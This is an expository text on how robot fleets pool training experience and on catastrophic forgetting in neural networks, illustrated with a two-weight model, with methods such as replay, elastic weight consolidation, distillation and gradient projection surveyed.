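Here G is the gain in skill, t is the time an attempt takes, d is how far the joints move (a stand-in for wear), h is the number of times a person has to help, and each λ is the weight given to one of the last three. Their policies were frozen during these sessions, so success, counted as 1, replaced G. Suppose the weight on time is 0.01 per second and the other weights are zero. A 48-second attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success then has an expected value of 0.20 − 0.48 = −0.28, so the robot should do something else.

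### Many robots for a day

If training takes H hours of experience and N robots each work u hours a day, collecting that experience takes H/(N × u) days. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 two-armed robots that practised packing a phone and its accessories into a box. They worked from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour off for lunch. Together they collected 660 hours of experience that day, about as long as a two-month-old baby has been awake. One robot working the same hours each day would have needed 96 days.

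The robots shared one policy, which already succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time after training on human demonstrations and corrections. Operators labelled each attempt as a success or a failure. After a failure, the software took a clip of up to three seconds from just before the end and searched the whole fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar stretches. It then trained the policy more often on what the successful robots had done at that point. With 16 robots, the trained policy succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent without this search. With 96 robots, it reached 98.3 per cent in tests on two robots that had contributed no data.

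This method needed no further demonstrations, but it still needed people to reset the scenes, label the outcomes and watch for danger. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 of the 96 robots were attempting a task at any moment. Faults took up 1.3 per cent of robot time, so resets and similar pauses must have taken up most of the other idle time.

Wang and colleagues trained a single policy for eight tasks, including restocking shelves, making tea and mixing cocktails. Sixteen robots practised for four hours, and people took over when a robot needed correcting. The robots' own attempts and the human corrections went into the same store. On the four longest tasks, the policy's average score for completed steps was 0.91, compared with 0.68 for one trained only on demonstrations.

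| Project | Robots | Experience | Period | What people did during collection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalashnikov and colleagues, QT-Opt | 7 | 580,000 grasps, about 800 robot-hours | 4 months | Swapped the objects every four hours in business hours | 96% on new objects |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues, MT-Opt | 7 | Nearly 800,000 attempts, about 5,600 robot-hours at 25 seconds each | 16 months | Labelled images of outcomes | 89% at lifting any object, 58% on average over 12 tasks |
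| Gupta and colleagues, turning an object | 1 | 60 robot-hours | 60 hours | Nothing | About 70% |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | About 60 robot-hours | 4 hours | Took over when necessary | Average score of 95% over 8 tasks |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, phone packing | 96 | 9,834 attempts, 660 robot-hours | 1 day | Reset scenes, labelled outcomes, watched for danger | 98.3% |

The QT-Opt figures imply only five seconds per grasp, so its hours may not be comparable with the others. The two fleets of 2026 could also manage with short runs because their policies had already learned a great deal. Both started from large models trained on images, text and robot movements, which the researchers then trained further on data from people performing the tasks.

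### Projects, benchmarks and fixed systems

Short runs also suit the way researchers work. A ten-year run would produce only one result, and a bad choice at the start could spoil it. In the phone-packing experiments, success with 16 robots ranged from 57.5 to 86.7 per cent depending on the settings. For example, sending the updated policy to the robots every 500 training steps worked better than sending it every 100 or every 1,500. The researchers could discover this only by training several times from the same starting point.

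Accumulating experience over a long period also makes it harder to tell what caused an improvement. In the QT-Opt project, each experiment reused data from the previous one. Kalashnikov and colleagues acknowledge that this limited how well they could control their comparisons on real robots, and they ran stricter ones in simulation.

Tests usually assume that the system does not change during testing. Kalashnikov and colleagues tested each of seven versions of the MT-Opt policy 100 times on each of 12 tasks. That makes 8,400 trials, or 58 hours of robot time at 25 seconds each. If the policies had kept learning during the trials, each score would have averaged the results of many different policies and might not have described the latest one.

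Benchmarks often score one short task at a time. Yue (2025), in *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale*, argues that a household robot would have to work for days or weeks, remember where the clothes are and adjust when the furniture moves. Most current methods instead produce fixed models for short tasks. Yue tests the methods in the thesis on existing simulated benchmarks, which makes them easy to compare with earlier methods but doesn't show how they would perform over weeks in a house.

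The separate, brief demonstrations that *Physical AI* found in research on robot development follow the same pattern. The survey recommends measuring a robot's range of skills, how well it retains and recombines them, how it adapts to changes in its body, how much risk its learning involves and how much effort its tutor puts in. A success rate on one task measures none of these things but is much easier to obtain within a single project.

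### What pooled experience can't supply

Short runs are sensible for many purposes. A child has to learn for herself because nobody can copy her parents' knowledge into her brain, but developers can easily copy a network's weights to any number of similar robots, so it would be wasteful for each robot to spend years learning to grip. Pooling experience from many robots also makes a policy less dependent on one robot's quirks. According to *Learning from Fleet Experience*, training with human corrections on a single robot could make a policy worse on the three harder tasks, perhaps because it had adapted too closely to one robot and one operator. Even the method without corrections made policies worse on two tasks when it used only eight robots.

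Each robot trained for the same length of time, so a larger fleet also had more data. These results therefore don't show that robots learn more from many short runs than from one long run. A fair test would compare 96 robots working for one day with one robot working for 96 days.

Whatever such a test found, 96 robots working for a day would gather 96 days of experience, but no robot's experience would span more than a day. They couldn't find out for themselves that a plant wilts after a week without water, because no robot would be there for both the cause and the effect. Adding robots shortens the time needed to collect a given amount of experience, but not the time needed to observe a slow process.

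A series of short runs can provide some of the stages of development. The MT-Opt robots first learned to lift any object, and sometimes picked up a toy sausage while doing so. A policy trained on data from all 12 tasks then lifted the sausage on request 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a policy trained for that task alone, with the same successful attempts but far fewer failures. Later learning built on earlier learning, but Kalashnikov and colleagues chose the tasks and decided when to add them. When a baby learns to walk, the new skill changes what she can reach and so what she learns next.

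Pooled training also teaches a robot little about its own body or the particular place where it works. A policy shared by thousands of robots can't include where one family keeps its laundry basket. *Physical AI* explains that a robot has to use feedback from its own movements to correct its model of its body after wear, damage or a change of load. Pooled training could supply the skills that all robots need, and each robot could learn the rest where it works. Each robot would then have to stay safe as it kept changing, and Billard and colleagues count lifelong learning with safety guarantees among the main long-term challenges in robotics.

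## Why neural networks forget what they learned earlier

A robot that learned a set of shared skills in fleet training could lose some of them as it keeps learning in one home. Such catastrophic forgetting can happen even in small networks learning easy tasks, and a model with two weights is enough to show how it happens.

### Two weights and two tasks

The model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

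f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A is to answer 1 to the input (1, 0), and task B is to answer 0 to the input (1, 1). The loss is half the squared error. If e is the model's answer minus the right one, each step of gradient descent therefore changes the weights by

−ηe × (x₁, x₂)

Both weights start at zero. In task A the second input is 0, so only w₁ changes, and it rises until the weights are (1, 0) and the answer is right. In task B both inputs are 1, so these weights give 1 + 0 = 1, but the correct answer is 0. Each step then lowers both weights by the same amount. With η at 0.25, the first step leads to (0.75, −0.25) and the second to (0.625, −0.375). Learning ends at (0.5, −0.5), which gives the correct answer to B, but the answer to A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

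The weights (1, −1) would solve both tasks. The model doesn't reach them because any two weights that add up to zero solve B, and gradient descent stops at the first such pair on its path. If training alternates between A and B, the weights approach (1, −1). So the model has enough capacity for both tasks, and it forgets because it learns them one after the other. It would lack capacity if a third task required the answer 1 to the input (0, 1), because no two weights could then solve all three tasks, whatever the order of training.

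Larger networks also do worse when they learn tasks one after another than when the tasks are mixed together. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained a network on 20 tasks in turn, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With five passes over each task's data, the network ended with an average accuracy of 43 per cent across all 20. When they shuffled the data from all the tasks together, the same kind of network reached 89 per cent.

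How much learning one task disturbs another depends on how far their inputs overlap. A step on B's example changes the answer to A by −ηe times the inner product of the two inputs, which here is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. If B's input were (0, 1), the inner product would be zero and learning B would not change the answer to A. Overlap also lets what is learned on one task help with another. If the right answer to (1, 1) were 1, the weights (1, 0) would solve B without any training on it. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, traces both generalisation and catastrophic forgetting to the same shared weights.

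### The first experiments

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989 with a network that learned to add. As French reports, they first trained it on the 17 sums of two digits from 1 to 9 that include a one, until it got them all right. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that include a two. Within five rounds, its score on the ones had dropped from 100 to 20 per cent. After five more it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. At first the network even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

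McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment compared a network with people from a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood. The volunteers had learned pairs such as "dax" and "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same nonsense syllables. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) compares the two results. When people had learned the second list as well as they were going to, they could still recall more than half of the first. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got a single item on the second one right, even though some of its inputs indicated which list each question came from. McCloskey and Cohen tried different numbers of units, different step sizes and longer training on the first list, but none of these solved the problem.

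In the two-weight model, the answer to A declines smoothly and only by half. Forgetting can be more severe in networks with several layers, where a small change in the weights can ruin earlier learning altogether. French calls the places where this happens "weight cliffs". Researchers had known for years that new learning disturbs old learning in these networks, but had often described the effect as mild or easy to avoid.

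Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks trained to reproduce their inputs. Such a network can model recognition if an item counts as familiar when the network reproduces it well. Ratcliff also found that with more learning, the networks often became worse at telling studied items from new ones, whereas people usually get better. One likely reason is that a network with enough practice at copying can copy any item, including new ones.

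### Fast and slow learning in the brain

New learning can also disrupt earlier learning in people. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* (1995) reports that learning a second movement task undid the first under some conditions but not others. Still, most of what people know survives new learning, and McClelland and colleagues proposed the theory of complementary learning systems to explain why.

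In the 1950s, surgeons removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. He then had great difficulty forming new memories of facts and events. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation but kept older ones. In some severe cases, the loss reaches back 15 years or more. Experiments on animals show a similar pattern. Rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested, while rats whose hippocampus was damaged later did much better. Memories must therefore change over time so that they no longer depend on the hippocampus.

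On the theory, this happens as follows:

1. The hippocampus quickly stores a new experience, separately from the knowledge in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.
2. Later, for instance during sleep, it reactivates the stored pattern. Recordings from rats support this: hippocampal cells that had been active together while a rat explored were active together again when it slept.
3. Each reactivation changes the connections in the neocortex a little, in between changes from other experiences.
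4. After enough of these changes, the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

McClelland and colleagues used a network designed by David Rumelhart to show why it would be a bad idea for the neocortex to store everything directly and at once, even though it could in principle. The network learned facts about eight plants and animals. They mixed all the facts together and changed the weights slightly after each one. After 200 passes through the facts, the network separated plants from animals, and after 500 it also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. Children's concepts seem to divide in a similar way. The psychologist Frank Keil asked children whether statements like "This chair is an hour long" were silly. He found that kindergartners tended to make only two or three distinctions between kinds of thing, while older children made more.

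McClelland and colleagues then taught the network that a penguin is a bird that swims and can't fly. When they trained it only on penguins, it learned quickly, but it came to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. When they mixed the penguin in with the old facts, it learned more slowly but with hardly any interference. Small steps also help because each experience is only one sample of the world, and a learner that changes a little each time averages over many of them.

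If the theory is right, children form concepts slowly partly because they have to add to their knowledge without damaging it. But "slow" here means in many small steps with varied examples, and a computer can run through 500 such passes in seconds.

The neocortex isn't always slow to learn. In an experiment that Dorothy Tse and colleagues published in 2007, rats learned over several weeks where to dig for each of six flavours of food. The rats then had one session with two new flavours in new places in the same arena, and remembered them the next day. Two days after that session, the researchers damaged the rats' hippocampus. The rats still remembered both the old and new places, but could learn no more. In an unfamiliar arena, one session wasn't enough even for healthy rats.

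McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, returned to Rumelhart's network to explain this. He trained it only on a trout, which swims like other fish, or only on a cardinal, which flies like other birds. The network learned both quickly and with little interference. The penguin again took longer and caused more interference, because it conflicted with what the network had learned about birds. The original study had happened to choose a difficult case. In the two-weight model, the trout corresponds to the version of task B in which the right answer is 1, so learning A also solves B.

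Earlier work on networks supports the same conclusion. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes Hetherington's technique of first training a network on many items of the same type as those it would learn later. French reports that this eliminated catastrophic interference for highly regular material. A learner with broad knowledge should therefore forget less when it learns something that fits what it knows, but it remains vulnerable to exceptions. McClelland accepts that the network is far too simple to fully capture how real brains learn.

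### Measuring forgetting

With many tasks, a single score can hide a lot. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the learner on every task each time it finishes one, and record the results in a matrix. The entry R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. For T tasks, they calculate:

average accuracy = [R(T, 1) + R(T, 2) + … + R(T, T)] / T

backward transfer = [(R(T, 1) − R(1, 1)) + … + (R(T, T−1) − R(T−1, T−1))] / (T − 1)

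Average accuracy describes the learner at the end. Backward transfer compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the accuracy just after the learner had trained on it. A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting, and a positive one means that later tasks improved the earlier ones. Here is a made-up example with three tasks in which guessing gives 50 per cent:

| Just trained on | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
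|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Task 2 | 70% | 93% | 55% |
| Task 3 | 60% | 75% | 94% |

The average accuracy is (60 + 75 + 94) / 3, or about 76 per cent. Backward transfer is [(60 − 95) + (75 − 93)] / 2 = −26.5 percentage points. The learner also shows a little forward transfer, because it scored 55 per cent on task 3 before training on it.

Neither average accuracy nor backward transfer is enough alone. A learner that reached only 76 per cent on each task but forgot nothing would have the same average accuracy as one that did better at first and then fell to an average of 76 per cent through forgetting. Backward transfer would be zero for the learner that forgot nothing, but also for one that never learned anything.

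In the experiment with rotated digits, training longer on each task made the network better at that task but worse overall, because it forgot more of the earlier ones. With one pass over each task's data, final average accuracy was 53 per cent and backward transfer was −8 points. With five passes, they were 43 per cent and −40 points. These figures imply that average accuracy just after training on each task rose from about 61 to 81 per cent, an improvement that final accuracy alone does not show.

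### Knowing which task it is

Results also depend on how much information the network has during the test. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) illustrates this with a network that learns handwritten digits two at a time. Suppose the pairs are 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on, and the test picture is a 3.

- In task-incremental learning, the network receives the information that the picture belongs to the pair 2 and 3, and only has to choose between them. Learning several musical instruments is similar, since a player always knows which one she is holding.
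- In domain-incremental learning, the network doesn't know the pair, but the question is the same for every pair, for instance whether the digit is even or odd. Learning to drive in different kinds of weather is an everyday case.
- In class-incremental learning, the network has to say which of the ten digits it is.

Van de Ven and colleagues trained similar networks on the pairs in sequence, without any protection against forgetting, and on all the digits at once:

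| Scenario | Guessing | Pairs in sequence | All digits at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 50% | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | 50% | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | 10% | 19.9% | 98.2% |

The last two digits make up about a fifth of the test pictures, so a score of 19.9 per cent is expected from a network that recognises those two almost perfectly and mistakes all the others for one of them. While the network trains on the final pair, "0" is never the right answer, so training lowers the probability the network gives to "0".

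Class-incremental learning would be hard even if the network forgot nothing, because it has to distinguish classes it has never seen together. A network can learn to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, and remember both distinctions without ever having been trained to tell 1 from 2. Preserving old abilities is therefore not enough. Elastic weight consolidation, a method that limits changes to important weights, scored 99.1 per cent in the task-incremental test but only 20.6 per cent in the class-incremental one.

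By contrast, separate networks for each pair scored 99.6 per cent. They forget nothing, but they work only if the task is known. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that the real challenge in task-incremental learning is to make learning one task help with another.

Much of a child's word learning is class-incremental. She may learn "dog" in the spring and "cow" in the summer, and when she names an animal, nobody tells her which season's words to choose from. But she still sees dogs in the summer, whereas in the standard tests the old examples never come back. The tests are closer to the situation of the Korean children adopted in France, who stopped hearing Korean.

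### Lost knowledge and knowledge that doesn't show

A low score shows that a network no longer gives the right answers, but the knowledge behind them may survive. Early studies counted an item as forgotten if the outputs weren't all within 0.5 of their targets, so a network could fail while its weights still held much of what it needed. Hetherington and Seidenberg therefore measured savings, an idea from the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. If learning something took n₁ steps the first time and relearning it takes n₂, then

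savings = (n₁ − n₂) / n₁

With a step size of 0.5, the two-weight model needs five steps to learn A to within 0.05 of the right answer. After learning B, it needs four steps to relearn A, so the savings are 20 per cent. French reports that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, but that later studies sometimes found deeper loss.

Rats can show this deeper loss too. French describes experiments in which rats learned to press a lever for food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again. Returning to 40 seconds took them as long as the change to 8 had, so there was no sign that the earlier training helped. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly. As in the networks, retention seems to have depended on whether the rats learned the intervals together or one after the other.

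Faster relearning, known as savings, doesn't necessarily show that a network retained the old material, because a trained network may learn any similar material faster than an untrained one. A fair test would compare relearning with learning new material of equal difficulty. The brain scans of girls adopted from China avoid this problem because the girls' brains responded to Chinese tones without any relearning.

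Hou and colleagues describe similar evidence from language models. Zheng and colleagues found that some of the decline in performance after further training is "spurious forgetting", in which the model keeps the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. For example, a model trained heavily on translation might translate a question that it could still answer.

Researchers can test whether a network's earlier layers still separate the old categories by freezing those layers and retraining only the last one on some old examples. If accuracy recovers with little training, the earlier layers must still separate them. The digit experiments hint that they do. A network given the pair that a digit belonged to still chose correctly 84.3 per cent of the time, so much useful information must have survived training on the later pairs. However, the class-incremental networks were trained separately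 and had a different output layer, so this result doesn't prove that they kept as much.

When a household robot stops folding towels, its owner can't tell at first whether it has lost the skill or still has it but no longer uses it. A few reminders may be enough if the robot still has the skill, but otherwise it may need as much practice as it did the first time.

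## Methods that protect earlier learning

A robot that learns a new task in someone's home usually can't go back to all the data from its old tasks, but its designers can keep something from them, such as a few old examples, a record of which weights mattered, or a copy of the earlier network. Methods for reducing forgetting differ mainly in what they keep, and the resources they need and their weaknesses follow from that choice.

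### Replaying old examples

Replay is the most direct method. In its usual form, it works like this:

1. Store some examples from each task in a memory.
2. At each training step on a new task, draw some examples from the new data and some from the memory.
3. Compute one gradient for all of them and update the weights.

In the two-weight model, learning task B (answer 0 to (1, 1)) spoiled performance on task A (answer 1 to (1, 0)). Training on a single stored example of A alongside B prevents this. Whenever w₁ falls below 1, the stored example produces an error that pushes it back up, and the weights settle at (1, −1), which solves both tasks. In the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus similarly stores experiences and replays them to the neocortex.

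*Beyond Expert Replay* (2026) uses typical replay settings for robots. A policy learns ten simulated tasks in turn, and the memory keeps 100 frames from each finished task, or 900 by the tenth. Old frames make up half of every batch. *Neuromorphic Continual Learning for Sequential Deployment of Nuclear Plant Monitoring Systems* (2026) stores 500 samples per task and adds 32 old samples to each training step.

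Replaying even a small amount of earlier data can help a model keep what it learned. In *Frozen in Time* (2026), a model of fluid flow trained first on simulations of flow past a cylinder and then on measurements of real cylinder flow. It lost its skill at the simulated flow within 20 passes through the new data and never recovered it. Mixing a small fraction of the simulated data into the later training largely restored the skill.

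Keeping more old data still helps. *Transfer Learning and Experience Replay for Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (2026) describes a network that predicts the airflow around cars and then adapts to 31 new cases. Compared with no replay, replaying 10 per cent of the old cases cut its errors on old designs by 16 to 21 per cent, replaying half cut them by 30 to 35 per cent, and replaying all cut them by 36 to 42 per cent. With a small memory, choosing a varied set of cases instead of a random one improved these figures by only one or two percentage points.

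A memory of past examples must either grow with the number of tasks or keep fewer examples of each. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2017) used a fixed memory of 2,000 images, which leaves 20 per class once there are 100 classes. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) found gains of 7 to 17 per cent from storing just one example per class. Repeated training on so few examples could lead a network to memorise them and learn nothing general, but they concluded that training on the new data at the same time limits this harm.

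A stored example can also become wrong. *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026) points out that in a changing process, the same inputs may have different correct answers at different times. A sensor reading that meant a sharp tool last year may mean a worn one now, and replaying last year's example would then train the model on a wrong answer.

### Generating or reconstructing the examples

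If designers can't store old data, they can try to produce substitutes. In 1995 the psychologist Anthony Robins proposed feeding a network random inputs before it learned anything new, recording its outputs, and rehearsing those input-output pairs later. *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017) replaced the random inputs with a second network that learns to produce realistic examples. The old classifier labels these examples, and the new one trains on them together with the new data. In the class-incremental digit test, van de Ven and colleagues reached around 90 per cent accuracy with either stored or generated digits.

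The generator also has to learn continually, and it learns about old tasks from its own output, so small faults can accumulate, as they do in a photocopy of a photocopy. Digits are also much easier to generate than most things a robot sees. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists declining sample quality and invented content among the drawbacks. The survey also describes storing a network's internal features instead of raw data, but those features stop matching the network as it changes. Screening generated data helps. In *RIFAR* (2026), a robot system generates old experience, checks its reliability and discards it after each stage of learning. Eight of the project's 16 graphics processors trained the policy, while the other eight generated and evaluated the replay.

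Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, do without a generator and reconstruct old examples from the network's weights. Under certain conditions, training drives the weights θ towards a weighted sum of the network's gradients on its training examples. The method starts with random inputs xᵢ and adjusts them, together with the coefficients λᵢ, to make this quantity small:

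‖θ − Σᵢ λᵢ∇f(xᵢ)‖²

Here ∇f(xᵢ) lists how fast the output for xᵢ changes with each weight. For the two-weight model, it is the input itself. After task A the weights are (1, 0), so they point in the same direction as the input the model learned from, although the input's size remains unknown.

Janetzky and colleagues added this method to six existing ones and improved the results of each. However, the theory covers only networks without certain common components, such as bias terms, and the number of examples to reconstruct grows with every task. The method also adapts a technique that others had developed as an attack on privacy, so a company that deletes its customers' records to protect their privacy may still hold some of the data if it keeps the trained network.

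### Penalising changes to important weights

Another approach stores no earlier examples and instead protects the network's weights. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which was partly inspired by research on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the tiny spines that carry connections between its neurons grow larger, and they stay large for months even if the mouse learns other things. When researchers erased those spines, the mouse forgot the skill.

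After a network has learned task A, EWC trains it on task B with the loss

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring with stiffness Fᵢ.

Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to that weight:

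Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)²

The average runs over inputs x from task A and over answers y drawn from the network's own predictions. F is large if a small change in a weight would noticeably change the network's output probabilities, and zero if it would have no effect, in which case the weight can change freely. Near a minimum of the loss, F also approximates the curvature of the loss, or how steeply it rises as the weight moves away from the minimum.

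The statistical argument for this penalty uses Bayes' rule, by which what A's data imply about the weights can serve as the starting assumption for learning B. That assumption is too complex to compute exactly, so EWC approximates it with a bell curve centred on the old weights and narrow where F is large.

For the two-weight model, suppose that correct answers scatter around the output with a variance of 1. Then F for each weight is the square of its input, which gives 1 for w₁ and 0 for w₂ after task A. Training on B minimises

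½(w₁ + w₂)² + (λ/2)(w₁ − 1)²

Both terms are zero at (1, −1), so the penalty finds the same solution as replay, whatever the value of λ.

EWC stores two extra numbers per weight, θ* and F. Penalties for several tasks can be added into one, so the memory this takes needn't grow with the number of tasks. But EWC can take more memory than replay. For a network with a billion weights, at two bytes per number, the extra numbers take up 4 gigabytes. The 900 robot frames in *Beyond Expert Replay*, each with two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, would take up about 0.3 gigabytes uncompressed.

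Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed way for each task. Earlier methods had given reasonable results on at most two such tasks. With EWC, a network learned many in sequence with only a modest rise in errors. Penalizing changes to every weight equally protected the first task fairly well but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. They also found that when the rearrangements were very different, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but shared those near the output.

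In the next experiment, an agent learned ten Atari games, returning to each several times. A score of 1 meant human level or better at one game, so the maximum total was 10. With ordinary training, the total stayed below 1, because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC it learned several, but it also had a few weights reserved for each game, a program that recognised which game it was playing, and a separate replay memory for each game. EWC's penalty for a game began only after 20 million frames, or about 93 hours of play at 60 frames a second.

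In a replication study, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that elastic weight consolidation (EWC) greatly reduces forgetting on rearranged and rotated digits, but found that it makes learning new tasks slightly less efficient.

### Where the penalty fails

EWC treats each weight separately, which can mislead it. Suppose that task A is now to answer 1 to (1, 1), and task B is to answer 0 to (1, 0). Starting from zero, A raises both weights equally to (0.5, 0.5). Each weight has a Fisher information of 1, because changing either one alone would change the answer to A. With λ at 1, training on B therefore minimises

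½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 0.5)² + ½(w₂ − 0.5)²

The minimum is at (0.25, 0.5), where the model answers 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B. Both answers are wrong, although the weights (0, 1) would solve both tasks. To reach those weights from (0.5, 0.5), w₁ must fall by 0.5 while w₂ rises by 0.5. The answer to A would stay the same throughout, but EWC penalises both changes. Changing λ doesn't help, because the two errors always add up to 0.5, so a larger λ reduces the error on A only by increasing the error on B.

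Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which has one entry for each weight, so it ignores how weights interact. The full matrix also has an entry for every pair of weights, but for a network with a million weights that means a trillion entries. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the Fisher estimate on a network that played Breakout by adding noise to its weights only in directions the estimate marked as irrelevant. The network's score still fell, so the estimate had missed some weights that mattered.

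Other methods that give each weight its own importance score share this weakness. Synaptic intelligence adds up how much each weight's changes lower the loss during training, so it needs no separate calculation at the end. In the example above, both weights move equally and get equal scores, so the penalty fails in the same way. Memory aware synapses, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to each weight, does no better on this example.

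Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, identifies another fault. Many programs calculate F from the correct answers in the training data rather than from answers drawn from the network's predictions. An example the network already gets right has a small loss gradient, so it adds little to F. With two classes, an example whose correct answer the network gives a probability of 0.6 adds 1,600 times as much as one at 0.99, yet the network can forget the second as easily as the first. In the two-weight model, the error on A is zero after training, so this version of F is zero for both weights and gives no protection.

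Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the loss gradient at the network's output. On ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other renditions of familiar objects, this raised accuracy over EWC by 2.00 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). The correction gives no weight to an example with a gradient of exactly zero, so it wouldn't help the two-weight model. More importantly, neither EWC nor the corrected version solves the class-incremental problem, because a network doesn't learn new distinctions by protecting the ones it already has.

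### Copying the earlier network's answers

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, protected what a network does and let its weights change freely. They kept a frozen copy of the old network and trained the new one to give similar answers. Training one network to imitate another is called distillation. The loss is

L_B(θ) + λ × D(f_old(x), f_θ(x))

where x is an input from the new task, f_old and f_θ are the old and new networks' answers, and D measures how far they differ. The cost is one extra network in storage and one extra answer for each new example.

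This works best when the new inputs contain something relevant to the old tasks. For example, if a network that recognises cups later learns furniture from photographs of kitchens, some of those photographs will contain cups. In the original two-weight example, however, B's only input is (1, 1). The old model outputs 1 for it and task B's target is 0, so with λ at 1 the output settles halfway, at 0.5. The weights end at (0.75, −0.25), which solves neither task.

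*Learning without Forgetting* avoids such a direct clash by giving each task its own outputs, but someone must then specify which task an input belongs to. In the class-incremental digit test, which withholds that information, the method's accuracy was only a little over 20 percent. Distillation also works well with replay. In 2017, *iCaRL* combined the two by training the new network to match the old network's outputs on stored images.

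### Projecting gradients away from old tasks

Designers can also restrict the direction of each training step. In the two-weight model, the answer to A changes only if the weights move along (1, 0). If g is the gradient for B and a is the direction that matters to A, the learner can remove the harmful part of the step:

g′ = g − (g·a / a·a) a

For a gradient along (1, 1), projection leaves (0, 1), so w₁ stays at 1 while w₂ falls until the weights reach (1, −1). Projection also solves the example that EWC couldn't. There, a is (1, 1) and B's gradient lies along (1, 0), so the remainder lies along (0.5, −0.5). EWC couldn't allow this combined movement, which leads to the weights (0, 1).

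| Protection (λ = 1 where it applies) | A: (1, 0) → 1, then B: (1, 1) → 0 | A: (1, 1) → 1, then B: (1, 0) → 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Answers 0.5 and 0 | Answers 0.5 and 0 |
| Replay | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| EWC | 1 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Distillation | 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| Projection | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

Orthogonal gradient descent stores directions from old examples. Each direction contains one number for every weight, so storing them soon takes a lot of memory in a large network. Gradient projection memory instead summarises, for each layer, the directions that earlier tasks use.

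Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method, gradient episodic memory, is less strict. It stores old examples and changes a training step only if the step would raise the loss on them, which it checks from the sign of an inner product. Performance on old tasks can therefore still improve. In their experiment with rotated digits, the method did as well as training on shuffled data. On a sequence of 20 image-classification tasks, its accuracy rose from about 49 to 65 per cent as the memory grew from 200 to 5,120 images.

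The weaker rule allows some drift from the weights learned on A. In the two-weight model, the loss on A is zero before B begins, so its gradient is zero and the method detects no conflict. With a step size of 0.25, the first step lowers w₁ from 1 to 0.75. The rule takes effect only after this step, and it holds w₁ at 0.75 instead of returning it to 1. Smaller steps reduce the drift.

Strict projection has the opposite problem, because it uses up the directions in which the weights can change. After A and B, the two-weight model has none left, so it could never learn a third task that required any change to its weights. A large network has far more directions, but each task uses some of them. The calculation is also accurate only for small steps, because in a network with several layers, the directions that matter change as the weights change.

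### Separate and growing parts

If tasks don't share weights, learning one can't damage another. *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016) builds on this idea by adding a new column of layers for each task and freezing the old ones, with connections that let the new column use what the old ones compute. The total size of separate networks grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Progressive networks grow roughly with the square of that number, since every new column connects to all the earlier ones, which makes 190 pairs of columns for 20 tasks. Janetzky and colleagues therefore overstate the growth of such systems when they describe it as often exponential.

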